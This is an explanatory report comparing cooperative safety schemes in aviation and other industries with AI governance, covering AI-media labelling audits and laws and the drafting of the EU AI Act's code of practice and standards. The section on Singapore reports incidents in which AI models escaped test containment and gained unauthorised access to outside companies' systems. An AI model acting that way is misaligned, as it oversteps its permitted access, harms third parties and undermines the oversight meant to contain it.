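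The team decides by consensus and cannot issue rules itself. It began with accident reports, which groups of experts used to break each crash down into a chain of events. They listed measures that might have interrupted the chain and ranked them by how much risk they would remove and how hard they would be to introduce. The members then agreed on a set of fixes and divided up the work. One early priority was crashes in which pilots flew an undamaged aircraft into ground they could not see. The team backed a system that warns pilots of terrain ahead, and the FAA made it compulsory, with a 2005 deadline for installing it in existing airliners.

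Since 2007 the team has also been able to use an FAA programme that combines flight recorder data with confidential reports from crews. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data after removing details that would identify an airline or pilot. If ten airlines each received one terrain warning a year on the approach to the same airport, none would notice a pattern in its own records. The pooled data would show all ten warnings in one place, and the FAA could redesign the approach before a crash. Airlines take part because the FAA generally promises not to use the shared data to punish them or their crews, except for crimes and deliberate violations.

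The FAA says that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the team's own effect, although people sometimes quote it as the team's achievement.

Flying was also becoming safer in countries with no such team. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculates that a passenger's worldwide risk of death roughly halved, from one in 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in the next decade. If American risk would have halved anyway, the total fall of 83% means that the team and other factors particular to the United States together cut the remaining risk by about two-thirds. This estimate is rough, because the periods do not match exactly and fatal crashes are so rare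 that one accident can change the figures considerably.

Collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 a regional airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the records but had not moved the helicopter route.

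### The objection from the 737 MAX

Cooperation may also make a regulator too trusting. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software acting on readings from one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing had not fully informed the regulator about changes to the software. A House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. After the first crash, an FAA analysis predicted about 15 more over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

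The safety team did not certify the 737 MAX, and letting a manufacturer check its own design for the regulator is very different from pooling flight data to find dangers everyone has missed. No study has shown that the FAA was slower to ground the aircraft because it cooperated with Boeing elsewhere. Still, both arrangements depend on companies being candid, and officials who work with a company as partners for years may find it harder to suspect it of hiding something.

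The 737 MAX crashes also show a gap in the official measure. Both happened abroad on foreign airlines, so American figures exclude the 346 deaths, even though an American company designed the aircraft and the American regulator approved it. A cooperative scheme can therefore meet its own target while harm occurs outside the area it measures.

### Conditions for success

Responsible Care had two of the features that people often use to explain aviation's success. Its member companies shared an interest in preventing another Bhopal, and outsiders could measure their toxic emissions. The table compares five schemes over the main periods studied.

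| Scheme | Outside checks | Serious penalty used | Legal force behind it | Shared fear of disaster | Measurable harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No visible gain |
| Palm oil certification | Yes | Loss of certificate | No | Weak | Yes | Real but small gain |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes, by contract | Yes, after 2013 | Partly | Most repairs done |
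| Nuclear power institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably large gain |
| Aviation safety team | Yes | Yes, by the FAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gain of unknown size |

The best-supported condition for success is outside monitoring combined with a penalty that somebody is prepared to use. Responsible Care had neither. The voluntary factory audits before 2013 provided some monitoring, but a bad report often had little consequence for the factory. Palm oil certification had auditors and a modest penalty, and it achieved a modest result. King and Lenox reach a similar view from their single case, proposing that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

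Good evidence also supports a legal backstop (a duty or penalty that applies if voluntary cooperation fails), though less than its advocates sometimes claim. The nuclear institute and the aviation team both worked beside a regulator that could shut down a plant or ground an aircraft, and the browser signals are further evidence for a backstop. But the Alliance got repairs done mainly through its members' buying power. Commercial pressure can apparently replace law when a few large customers agree on what they want and can check whether they are getting it. Palm oil buyers had less influence over the growers who mattered most, the owners of forested land, who could sell uncertified oil to someone else.

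A shared interest in avoiding accidents helps bring companies together but is not enough. King and Lenox explain that chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect through public relations while pollution continues. Airlines also care about their image, but advertising can do little to protect it if their aircraft keep crashing.

We can find out whether a scheme works only if the harm it targets can be measured. There is weaker evidence that being able to measure the harm makes a scheme work. King and Lenox could show Responsible Care's poor results only because American law already required factories to report emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

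Pattberg and Widerberg list nine conditions for successful partnerships, including good leadership, precise goals, secure funding and full-time staff. They took the conditions from earlier research and discussed them with civil society organisations, but did not test how much each one matters. Partnerships with staff tend to achieve more, but promising partnerships probably also find it easier to raise the money to hire staff. The condition about the problem itself may be more useful for AI, as they report that partnerships do better where the parties' interests already converge and a solution is easy to identify.

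None of these studies shows that involving more parties by itself improves results. The Accord gave workers' representatives half the votes and a way to enforce decisions, which is rare among the schemes that MSI Integrity examined, but the compromise over palm oil produced a looser standard. All five schemes in the table are well known and differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

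### Singapore's comparison of AI with aviation

In September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Teo pointed to the thousands of standards that govern how companies build and maintain aircraft and how authorities run airports and airspace. She argued that without such assurance, passengers and crew would not board, and aviation would never have grown.

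Much of today's aviation safety came from decades of learning from crashes after the public had started to fly. Barnett puts the risk of death in 1968–1977 at one in 350,000 boardings, more than 20 times the risk in 2008–2017, yet people flew in growing numbers. Passengers did have some assurance, because aviation had regulators long before then. Teo similarly wants Singapore to build safeguards alongside AI adoption rather than wait for a finished system.

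Comparison with other industries suggests a sensible direction for Singapore's outside monitoring of AI. Its AI Safety Institute tests models, and AI Verify, a toolkit developed in Singapore, helps companies check whether their systems' results are fair and robust. Outside monitoring goes much further in aviation, because investigators can examine a crash independently of the airline and the manufacturer and publish their findings.

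The larger gap is in penalties and law. An airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft that no authority has certified. The Singaporean measures that Teo listed are tests, guidance and research cooperation. They resemble aviation's cooperative work, but no regulator backs them, and none requires an AI company to hold a certificate before releasing a model. Teo presents them as early steps, saying that arrangements like aviation's will be needed "in time to come".

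AI companies also have a weaker shared interest in avoiding accidents than the aviation industry does. Pilots can die in a crash, and passengers can refuse to board. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who never chose to use the system, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool, or on outside organisations such as Hugging Face. Lee also reports that Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in another company's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

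Aviation's methods would transfer best to these incidents. Several companies' models escaped tests that were supposed to contain them, and each escape had a definite time, place and technical cause. If developers had to report such escapes quickly to a common pool, the others could check their own test environments for the same fault within days. They could do this without agreeing on what safe AI means in general, but somebody outside the companies would have to receive the reports and, as the helicopter route in Washington showed, have the authority to make a company act on them.

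## Labelling AI-generated media

Labelling AI-made pictures, video and sound is the fullest attempt so far to have AI companies, platforms and users work together on one safeguard. The industry agreed on a technical standard in the early 2020s, and voluntary rules for using it followed in 2023. China, India, the European Union and California have since made parts of the system compulsory.

### One video from generator to viewer

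The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and the clip lost its Content Credentials on all eight platforms. OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app in March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Video After Sora*, but videos from other generators pass through the same stages.

Sora attached a Content Credentials record to the clip, listing OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the clip's source. To produce such a record, software computes a short code from the video's data and signs it with a secret key. If somebody changes the video or the record, the signature no longer matches and a checking tool reports the problem. But anyone can delete the whole record, and the video then looks like any file that never had one.

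Sora also added a visible logo and an invisible watermark to its videos. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screen recording, which does not copy any metadata. But it holds much less information than a signed record, and often only the company that added it can read it. In October 2025, OpenAI still kept its detector for internal use.

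A video can lose the logo and metadata that identify it as AI-generated before anyone uploads it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button kept the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not. Outside services offered to remove the logo, some paying customers could download videos without it, and the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata. OpenAI could have fixed most of these problems itself.

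Platforms usually convert an uploaded video into several sizes and formats, which can discard its metadata. To keep the metadata, a platform has to read it before converting the video, then attach it to the new versions or store it where users can look it up.

Platforms also sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it, Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator. In the Post's test, only YouTube informed viewers, in a description they had to click to open. The Decoder's *YouTube will try to automatically flag AI videos starting this month* (2026) reports that YouTube has since moved its labels to below the player on long videos and onto the picture on short ones. In May 2026 YouTube also began introducing automatic labels for realistic AI video that creators had not disclosed. Creators can contest a label, but it is permanent if C2PA data confirm that AI made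 the whole video.

Viewers may ignore a mark even if it survives every stage. In October 2025, three Sora clips that appeared to show police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views. Although the logo was visible, NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found people citing the clips as evidence of real events, according to Chakrabarti in *AI Labels Don’t Tell Consumers Whether An Ad’s Claims Are Real*.

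### The coalition and the Partnership

Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, formed a coalition called C2PA in 2021 to develop Content Credentials. It now lists hundreds of members, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee. C2PA defines the format of Content Credentials, but using it is voluntary, even for members. In March 2026 Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its own AI site.

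Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has tried to settle how companies should behave when they make or spread synthetic media. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016, and Apple joined in 2017. It now has more than 120 partners, most of them civil society organisations. Companies contribute money, civil society organisations pay no dues, and both are represented on the board. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

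The Partnership published its framework for synthetic media in February 2023, with separate guidance for builders (who make the tools), creators (who use them) and distributors (who publish the results). *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) reviews reports by 11 organisations on how they had applied the framework. Leibowicz and Cardona both worked for the Partnership, and the organisations described their own conduct, so the reports help explain their decisions but cannot establish how often companies follow the framework.

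Some of those decisions involved no handover between companies. The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, told viewers so at the start and captioned each altered face. It could guarantee the label because it both made and broadcast the film. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, refuses some requests for misleading videos about sexual health or cryptocurrency. Those refusals keep its software from producing the videos, so they help even if every platform ignores labels.

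The distributors wanted the builders to do more. The dating app Bumble thought C2PA's standard could solve its detection problems if the whole industry supported it. TikTok reported that more marking by builders would greatly help its own labelling. Yet in Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools. Some builders were adding marks by then, so a shortage of marks cannot fully explain the missing labels.

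A later study, *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), draws on interviews with 23 people who work on synthetic media. Thirteen came from organisations that had helped with the framework or with the Partnership's earlier oversight of a Facebook competition to build deepfake detectors. The other ten were policymakers in Europe and North America.

The interviewees generally thought that marks and detectors were worth improving but could not solve the problem, because viewers cannot tell from an "AI" label whether a picture is misleading. They wanted labels to show what had been changed and where the picture came from. Several doubted voluntary rules. One person from industry said that voluntary commitments were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though useful for understanding why companies sign them. Others valued voluntary rules mainly as preparation for law. A participant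 from the media said that companies are very protective of their screen space, which may help explain why platforms that can read a mark still do not show it.

Leibowicz worked full-time for the Partnership and had led both projects. She disclosed this, says the Partnership had no editorial control, and added the policymakers partly to include likely critics. Many interviewees had also chosen to take part in the Partnership's work, so they probably already favoured cooperation. That makes their criticism of voluntary rules more persuasive and their praise for cooperation less so. The study did not measure whether the framework changed any company's conduct.

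### What platforms show

The first tests examined whether platforms displayed labels, and later ones examined other parts of the system. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test, conducted with the human rights group WITNESS, of the tools AI companies provide for checking content. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports Resemble AI's count of advertisements. Resemble AI has a commercial interest in detection.

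| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms | 169 labelled correctly (33%); the best platform reached 55% |
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it; none kept the metadata |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted across five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
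| Indicator and WITNESS, August 2026 | Detection tools from 13 AI companies, 243 tests | Seven companies had no dedicated public tool; one of the other six tools caught all its own company's images |
| Resemble AI, October 2026 | Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands | 2 of 3,379 files flagged as AI disclosed it |

Indicator used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and LinkedIn and Pinterest each handled only two of the three, which probably explains the 67% figure in March 2026. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but could not read the more complex C2PA data that Google used. If the three AI companies had written their marks in a form that both platforms read, the platforms could have labelled nearly everything in the test without better detection technology.

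Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images, even though its owner, Meta, makes one of the three generators tested and helps to run C2PA. Poor coordination between companies cannot be the only reason for the missing labels, because Meta controlled both the generator and the platform for some of the images.

These audits were also fairly easy tests, because the content came straight from well-known generators and nobody had tried to remove the marks. Someone who wanted to deceive others would probably remove them first, so the share of deceptive AI content that gets a label could be much lower than these rates.

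Resemble AI's count needs more caution, because detection software can mistake a real picture for a synthetic one and the law does not require a label on every advertisement that uses AI. Resemble classed 70% of the AI media it found as designed to look real. Even if half the items it flagged were not AI-generated, two disclosures would amount to about one in 850, so false alarms alone cannot explain the low rate.

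### Whether labels change beliefs

The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, which found that labels effectively informed people that AI-made content was fake. People who know that content is fake may still believe what it claims.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested AI labels on written headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

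Video may be harder to discount. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants fake videos of people confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence on judgements of guilt, but the confession still affected some people who believed the warning.

Labelling only some content can also mislead people. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and left others unmarked, which made people more likely to believe the unmarked ones. That study concerned fact-checking, but if platforms label half of all AI video, viewers might similarly take the other half for real footage.

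This risk influenced California's law. The 2024 Act required AI companies to let users add a visible label. Senator Becker told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. The June 2026 version of SB 1000 dropped the requirement. Hidden marks do not fully avoid the problem, because platforms will have to turn them into something viewers can see.

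### How the law arrived

By December 2026 all four jurisdictions had duties in force, although they divide the work differently.

| Place | AI companies | Platforms | People and organisations that post |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels and hidden metadata, since 1 September 2025 | Check uploads and label AI content, since the same date | Must declare AI content |
| India | Visible labels and hidden metadata, since 20 February 2026 | Large platforms must ask uploaders and check the answers, since the same date | Must answer when a large platform asks |
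| European Union | Machine-readable marks, since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | No separate duty in the AI Act's article on labelling | Organisations must label deepfakes, since 2 August 2026 |
| California | Hidden marks and a free checking tool, since 2 August 2026 | Must show marks and not knowingly strip them, from 1 January 2027 | No general duty in the AI Transparency Act |

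China's rules come closest to covering the whole chain. A platform that finds AI metadata in an upload must label the content as AI-made. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-made. With neither metadata nor a declaration, a platform that detects signs of AI must label the content as suspected AI-made. The weaker labels let a platform act without claiming more than it knows. India also requires platforms to check uploaders' declarations, so that uploaders cannot avoid a label simply by falsely denying that the content is synthetic.

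The European duty on people who post is narrower and applies only to those who use AI professionally, so a person who shares a deepfake for private amusement does not have to label it. The duty also covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The EU produced a voluntary labelling code to help companies comply. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and member states took part in the process. Six independent experts led the drafting and took comments in three rounds. Because the experts wrote the text and the Commission and member states judged whether it was adequate, the process was closer to a thorough consultation than to shared decision-making.

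The experts concluded that no single marking technique was good enough. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories must use at least two layers where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark. If a platform strips the metadata from a video, the watermark may still reveal its origin.

According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026), several requirements were weakened during drafting. The final code made it optional to provide detailed information on a file's origin, to offer visible marks, and to use forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content. The drafters made forensic detection optional because they considered it too immature to meet the law's standard. It is unclear from the changes alone whether industry pressure led to the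 other two. The final code also set a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making marks work across systems, which addresses the fault that kept LinkedIn and Pinterest at 67%.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission, and Indicator counts 82 signatories to the section for AI providers. A company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. One that refuses has to prove that its own method works. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that it may also face closer scrutiny. Websites faced no such consequence for declining to adopt Do Not Track.

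California's revised law applies to more companies than the original. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so small AI services must now mark their output too. They may direct people to another organisation's checking tool instead of building their own.

Three academics who led the European work on marking said in a statement that California's law had helped them define and negotiate their rules (EIN Presswire, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). An AI company can therefore probably build one marking system for both markets, which makes compliance cheaper and gives platforms fewer formats to read.

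### What changed after the deadlines

AI companies marked more content and released more tools around the time the laws took effect. Indicator found that some had publicly committed to watermarking only after the European and Californian duties began. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Meta, TikTok and other companies had recently introduced detectors. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

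The timing is good evidence that the law had some effect, although the American elections in November gave companies another reason to act. Compliance was still incomplete in August, when seven companies had no public detector even though California had passed the law two years earlier. Some may have believed that the EU's later deadline for existing systems gave them more time, but that would not have excused them in California.

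There is less evidence that viewers saw more labels because of the law. Both of Indicator's platform audits came before the European and Californian duties, and California's duty on platforms had not begun by December 2026. TikTok claims to have labelled more than three billion AI videos, according to *Content Credentials (C2PA)* on the marketing site Make Influence, but that total means little without the number of AI videos TikTok failed to label.

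When makers leave the marks in their content, platforms are the weakest part of the system, and California's staggered deadlines contributed to this. LinkedIn and Pinterest have shown that they can display the marks when the format is right. California's duty on platforms, if enforced, should therefore help viewers more than another improvement in watermarking.

### Tools that add no marks

Platform duties do little to stop people who avoid marks altogether. A person can download an open model, delete the code that adds the mark and run the model on a private computer. From January 2027, California will bar websites that host downloadable AI systems from knowingly offering ones that lack the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). This should make such systems harder to find, but it won't remove copies that people already have, and hosts outside the state's reach can continue to offer them.

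Detectors do not reliably identify AI-generated media when visible labels are missing. ChatGPT failed to identify as fake 92% of the Sora videos that NewsGuard gave it without the visible logo. NewsGuard reports that Google's Gemini recognised all five test pictures from Google's own generator, even with the visible marks removed. Five pictures are a tiny sample, but Gemini's better result is to be expected, because Google puts an invisible watermark in its pictures and builds software to find it. A detector of this kind cannot recognise a picture from a tool that adds no watermark.

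Marks can also mislead if someone counterfeits them, and Becker warned the Assembly committee about these spoofing attacks. A politician could use one to make a genuine recording of a bribe look synthetic. Signed metadata are harder to forge than a simple watermark, but a platform that trusts any mark it finds would help the forger.

Another approach is to mark genuine content. From 2028 California will require makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer such marks on new devices, so that a photographer can prove where a picture came from. This would help newsrooms and courts more than a witness who films police violence on an old phone, and could hurt that witness if viewers came to distrust everything without a mark. Bandara fears that people will come to mistrust every picture and video until someone has authenticated it.

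Even an accurate mark cannot show whether a claim is true. Chakrabarti, who works on advertising labels at Meta, describes a campaign in which a supposed doctor from a London hospital trust appeared to lose weight by wearing a patch. Google's tool found the company's watermark in the footage, which confirmed that AI was involved, but it could not show whether AI had altered only the doctor's face or invented the doctor, the treatment and the result. The hospital trust gave patients the information they needed by calling the posts completely fraudulent.

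## The European Union's code of practice and technical standards

The European labelling code is one of several documents that fill in the details of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act states most duties in general terms and relies on people outside the legislature to work out what a company has to do. Independent experts finished a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, about ten weeks late. European standards bodies had until April 2025 to write technical standards for high-risk uses of AI, but the first one did not appear until October 2026.

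### Duties on models and duties on uses

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini do. Its developer must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Because the most capable models may pose "systemic risk", their developers must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

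An AI system counts as high-risk because of what people use it for. The main high-risk uses are in hiring, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) estimates that 10–15% of all AI systems are high-risk. The company that makes a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. In most cases the company assesses its own compliance.

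Suppose a firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of an OpenAI model. OpenAI has to meet the rules for the model, the firm has to meet the high-risk rules for the tool, and the employer has to follow the instructions and have somebody oversee the results. If the tool marks women down, the high-risk rules are meant to protect them, but the EU has postponed those rules. The rules for the model will probably do little to help.

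The Act does not specify how much bias is acceptable or how a company should measure it. Harmonised standards are meant to settle such questions for high-risk systems. These are European technical standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can cite in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees must prove that the firm does not comply.

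*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI models late in the negotiations and left the rules for them rather vague. Ordinary standard-setting was too slow for the short timetable, so lawmakers provided for a code of practice.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, started the drafting process in September 2024. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance.

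The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of 10 July. After each draft, they took written comments and discussed it with participants before writing the next version. Participants could persuade the chairs to change the text but could not block it, so this too was a consultation, though a very large one. Officials often describe the process more favourably. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the Commission adviser Juha Heikkilä praises the independent chairs and the "multi-stakeholder aspect".

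Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. This was reasonable, since they would have to carry out the code and knew what each test would cost. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, treats the workshops as a privilege. Kroet (2025) reports in Euronews that the group and its partner LobbyControl used interviews with insiders and lobbying papers to conclude that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the firms the two groups named.

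Some of those firms and the American government complained that the code was too strict. Meta publicly criticised the early drafts, and the United States' mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. How the wording changed is a better test of whether the text was balanced than the fact that both sides complained, because one side may have had more to complain about.

### Two provisions from draft to draft

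The first two drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. In March 2025 the chairs moved it to a list of other risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups protested, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act. The final code partly reverses that change. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but a developer can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

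The change in March suited companies that wanted a shorter list. A respectable legal argument also supported it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

Early drafts of the code asked developers to check for copyright problems before they acquired a dataset from another company. By March this had weakened to a promise to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier had respected websites' refusals to have their content collected. The final code has no separate measure on purchased data, though developers must still respect such refusals when they collect data from the web themselves. Copyright holders' organisations criticised the result.

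The drafts therefore support the campaigners' claim that the rules became weaker, at least on copyright, but they do not show whose comments persuaded the chairs. On discrimination, the timing suggests that pressure from Parliament and civil society also had some effect. To establish who influenced the chairs, a researcher would need the comments on each provision and a record of what developers told the chairs in the separate workshops.

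### Who signed, and what a signature changes

The final code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The Commission had published a list of signatories by 11 August 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

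Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's briefing, stresses that the code creates no binding duties. The duties come from the Act, and they began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025 whether or not the developer had signed the code. The Commission told Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But signatories are not presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised standards create that presumption.

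Meta therefore still has to comply and must find another way to show that it does. The code may also influence what the Commission expects of all developers. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. The Act itself requires developers to evaluate these models, but the call for outside evaluators comes from the code, which allows exceptions, for instance if a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If the Commission uses the code to interpret the Act, a company gains little by refusing to sign.

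### How a European standard gets written

The EU has used harmonised standards since 1985, mostly to make products such as toys and medical devices safe. They can save companies money, because each one no longer has to invent its own way of meeting the law, as *Making digital regulation work* (2025) notes. A standard goes through these stages:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standard should cover.
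2. Experts nominated by national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, write a draft in working groups.
3. The national bodies invite public comments, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The national bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are responsible for developing the EU's technical standards for AI. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, listed in its *General FAQ*, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

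The Commission can attend JTC 21's meetings but cannot write the standards. When it answered an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it had seven officials registered as observers. These officials explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said that it did not interfere in the work of the two standards bodies and was not responsible for what they produce. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice expected the Commission to monitor standards closely. The European Commission replied that it accepted that duty, but that the standards bodies should decide the technical content.

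### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders cannot easily check who writes the AI standards, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants and their code of conduct restricts naming other participants. Commission officials can see a list, but it gives only the national body that nominated each expert, not the expert's employer.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, which together made up 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands and making much the same point, when "they all have the same line manager".

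The Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group sent out in March 2025. Yet two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The campaigners' count and the questionnaire both have obvious weaknesses, since people who advertise their work on LinkedIn or answer questionnaires may not be typical. Consultants may also explain part of the gap. Without them, companies made up only 38% of the campaigners' sample, and consultants could have ticked "independent" on the questionnaire.

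Influence depends on more than numbers. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU also helps such groups pay for experts. Its yearly grants, which cover all their standards work, average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. Large companies can spend far more, and they often bring an internal policy that can serve as the first draft of a standard.

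### Why the standards were late

According to the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, the Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show respect for fundamental rights. It is much harder for engineers to agree on how far a hiring tool's error rates may differ between men and women than on how hot a toy may get before it burns a child's hand. The legislature had given JTC 21 no numerical limit for that difference in error rates.

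The Commission also wants standards precise enough for two inspectors to reach the same result. Its checklist requires reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that apply to the product, not the company's competence. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. Many companies would have preferred looser standards, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants favoured best practice over enforceable requirements.

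The Commission rejected the obvious existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's rules on quality management because it is based on a different idea of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, among other things, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Adopting an existing standard would have been quicker. Global companies also had an interest in staying close to international standards, so the decision shows that large companies did not get everything they wanted.

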